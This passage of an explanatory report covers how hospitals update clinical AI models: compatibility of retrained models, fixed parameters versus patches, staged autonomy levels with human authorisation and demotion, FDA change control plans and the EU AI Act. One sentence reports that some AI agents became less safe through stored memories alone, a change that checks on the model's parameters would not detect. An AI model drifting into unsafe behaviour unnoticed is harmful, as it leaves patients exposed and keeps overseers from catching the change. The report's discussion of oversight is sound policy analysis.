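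In the example, the old model got 4,500 letters right and the new one still gets 4,250 of those right, so $C$ is 94%. If the new model's 250 mistakes had all been among the old model's 500, $C$ would have been 100%, and doctors would have missed only 25 of them.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates on three datasets, including one on deaths in hospital. They added a penalty for errors on cases the old model had handled correctly, which improved compatibility but could reduce accuracy.

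Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They trained an adapter that reduced newly introduced errors by up to 40%, for example when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Those results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how much a doctor would benefit.

Compatibility matters most when people have had time to learn the old model's weaknesses. Doctors have little time to do so if their hospital releases a model every seven weeks, but they will probably have formed strong habits if it updates yearly. Before any release, the hospital should tell doctors which kinds of error have become more common and show them examples. It should also tell them about patches. If a patch fixes the blood thinner line, doctors may stop checking that line, and they would have to start checking it again if the hospital withdrew the patch.

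### The case for fixed parameters

Never retraining a model in high-stakes use avoids many of these problems. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that, when they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved "locked" algorithms and reviewed later updates separately. If the parameters stay fixed, the hospital keeps using the model it tested, and every later change is a patch it can withdraw individually.

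The output patients receive depends on the patches as well as the parameters. After 200 new patches, the hospital is using a system that nobody has tested as a whole. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe through stored memories alone, so checking that their parameters were still the approved ones would not have detected the change.

Patches also each tend to get less testing because there are so many of them. A hospital that adds ten a week makes 520 changes a year. Testing each on 300 letters would take 156,000 letters, compared with 12,000 for testing four retrained models on 3,000 each. Patches might also interact with each other, and 100 patches form 4,950 pairs.

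The objection is a good reason not to treat patches as harmless settings, but it doesn't show that retraining is safer. The hospital can address most of it by grouping ordinary patches into a monthly release and testing them together. At 3,000 test letters per release, this takes 36,000 a year. Urgent patches could still take effect at once, with a narrow scope and a review at the next monthly release. Every combination of model and patches should have its own version number, so that approval applies to the whole system.

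On balance, fixed parameters are a sensible default where a rare error could kill, because the hospital will struggle to collect enough tests to approve a new model. However, the model will still make its original errors, and they will reappear in its drafts if the correction memory goes offline, so the software should then stop drafting or warn the doctor. The hospital also has to make sure that the parameters are fixed, because a model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

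### Autonomy levels

Approval of a version doesn't settle how much it may do without review. Weber and Taneja set this separately for each skill, with four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observation | Watch people work and form hypotheses, without producing anything | Guide the observation |
| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Review every output |
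| L1, draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approve each one before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Step in only for exceptions |

A person must authorise every move up a level. The first move, from observation to the sandbox, otherwise requires only a set number of sessions. Later moves also require a low and falling correction rate. The agent moves down automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit, or when the system becomes too uncertain because requests no longer resemble earlier ones. To regain a level, the agent must meet all the criteria again and receive a new authorisation.

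This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken demotion wastes some staff time, while a mistaken promotion can harm a patient. At the hospital, discharge letters would stay at L1 as long as a doctor signs each one. A lower-risk skill, such as converting an approved letter to another layout, might reach L2.

At L2, people no longer read most outputs, so the correction rate is a poor trigger for demotion unless the hospital keeps reviewing a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 200 outputs a month and catch 70% of errors, and the system demotes the skill if they correct more than six. With a true error rate of 2%, this rule would demote the skill needlessly about one month in 40. If the error rate rose to 6%, it would demote the skill in about three months out of four.

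Weber and Taneja also separate three causes of declining scores. If the professional's own method has changed, the system should collect new examples. If the agent has got worse, it should be rolled back to an earlier version and reviewed more often. If the scoring criteria have changed, the old scores need recalculating. For example, when the hospital adopts a new antibiotic guideline, doctors will correct more letters, but a rollback won't help because the earlier version also predates the guideline.

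They don't specify what happens to a skill's level when retraining replaces the model. That level was based on the old model's performance, so the hospital should return the skill to L1 after retraining or a large change to the patches, and raise it again only when the new version performs well enough.

### US rules on planned changes

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that plans to retrain a model every few months would therefore face a series of reviews. It can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device, and then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

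The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to the legal publication National Law Review. A plan should have three parts:

1. A description of each planned modification.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications, with criteria that each one must meet.
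3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the FDA's recommendation that the release part of the protocol cover monitoring in real use and criteria for rollback. The recommendations aren't binding, and a plan is optional. The underlying law, which Congress passed in December 2022, binds the FDA and manufacturers. Under it, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new submission.

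In a webinar on the earlier version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained how to apply a plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan describes the modification, then whether it followed the plan's methods and met the performance criteria. If either answer is no, it must determine whether the change needs a new submission. Suppose the plan allows quarterly retraining on corrected letters and requires no failures in 300 allergy cases. A model with one failure can't be released under the plan, even if it is better than the current model in every other way.

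To guard against gradual decline, the officials also said the risk assessment should explain how the device, after all its modifications, will stay as safe and effective as the unmodified version. The assessment should also cover the combined effect of the modifications, which OpenAI's separate tests of each change failed to do. The law contains a similar safeguard for new devices. If a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparison with an older device that has a plan, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan.

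It is unclear whether a plan can include patches. The previous version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), was written for devices whose "AI model" the manufacturer modifies automatically or by hand. Its scope and definitions don't mention prompts or a correction memory. The official summary of the 2025 version refers more broadly to "planned device modifications", which could include changes to these. A plan also has to describe specific modifications in advance, but a manufacturer can't describe a patch before the error occurs. It could try to describe a type of patch and the tests it must pass, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such questions with it early.

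Patches left out of a plan are still subject to the general rule. A new instruction that could significantly affect safety may need a submission even though it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The manufacturer must document smaller changes, and the reasons for them, in its own quality system.

These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and US law excludes some health software from that category. A program that only drafts letters for a doctor may not be covered, while one that recommends doses is more likely to be.

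### EU rules on systems that keep learning

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. One of them, Article 15, requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loop. For example, a model might write the wrong allergy in a patient's records and later read it back as input.

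Article 43 requires a new *conformity assessment* after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. In this assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's plans, except that the provider carries out the assessment itself for many kinds of high-risk system.

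The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the dates when the requirements for high-risk systems apply but did not change these provisions of Articles 15 and 43.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
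| Article 43 | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect until the high-risk rules above apply |

The last date follows from the law's structure. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the Act's general application date for provisions without their own dates, such as Article 43. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have their own dates, so a provider has little reason to carry out an assessment before those rules apply.

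Systems already in use before the later dates come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A hospital that bought a system in 2027 could bring it under the rules by significantly changing its design in 2029, but it isn't clear whether an ordinary retraining run would count as such a change.

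Neither article mentions prompts or memory, but both refer to changes in the *system*, which is a broader term than the model. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A correction memory that stores doctors' edits and retrieves them without anyone's approval seems to fit that description, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. An instruction that a pharmacist writes by hand probably doesn't, because nothing about it is automatic. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether a model that people retrain and approve every few months "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

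The EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider could therefore argue that a handwritten patch or retraining run planned in that assessment isn't substantial, whether or not the system counts as learning. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

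The uncertainty matters to the hospital because, under the Act, it becomes the new provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then generally supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. Before adding its own patches or retraining the model, the hospital should get written confirmation from the supplier of which changes the original assessment covers.
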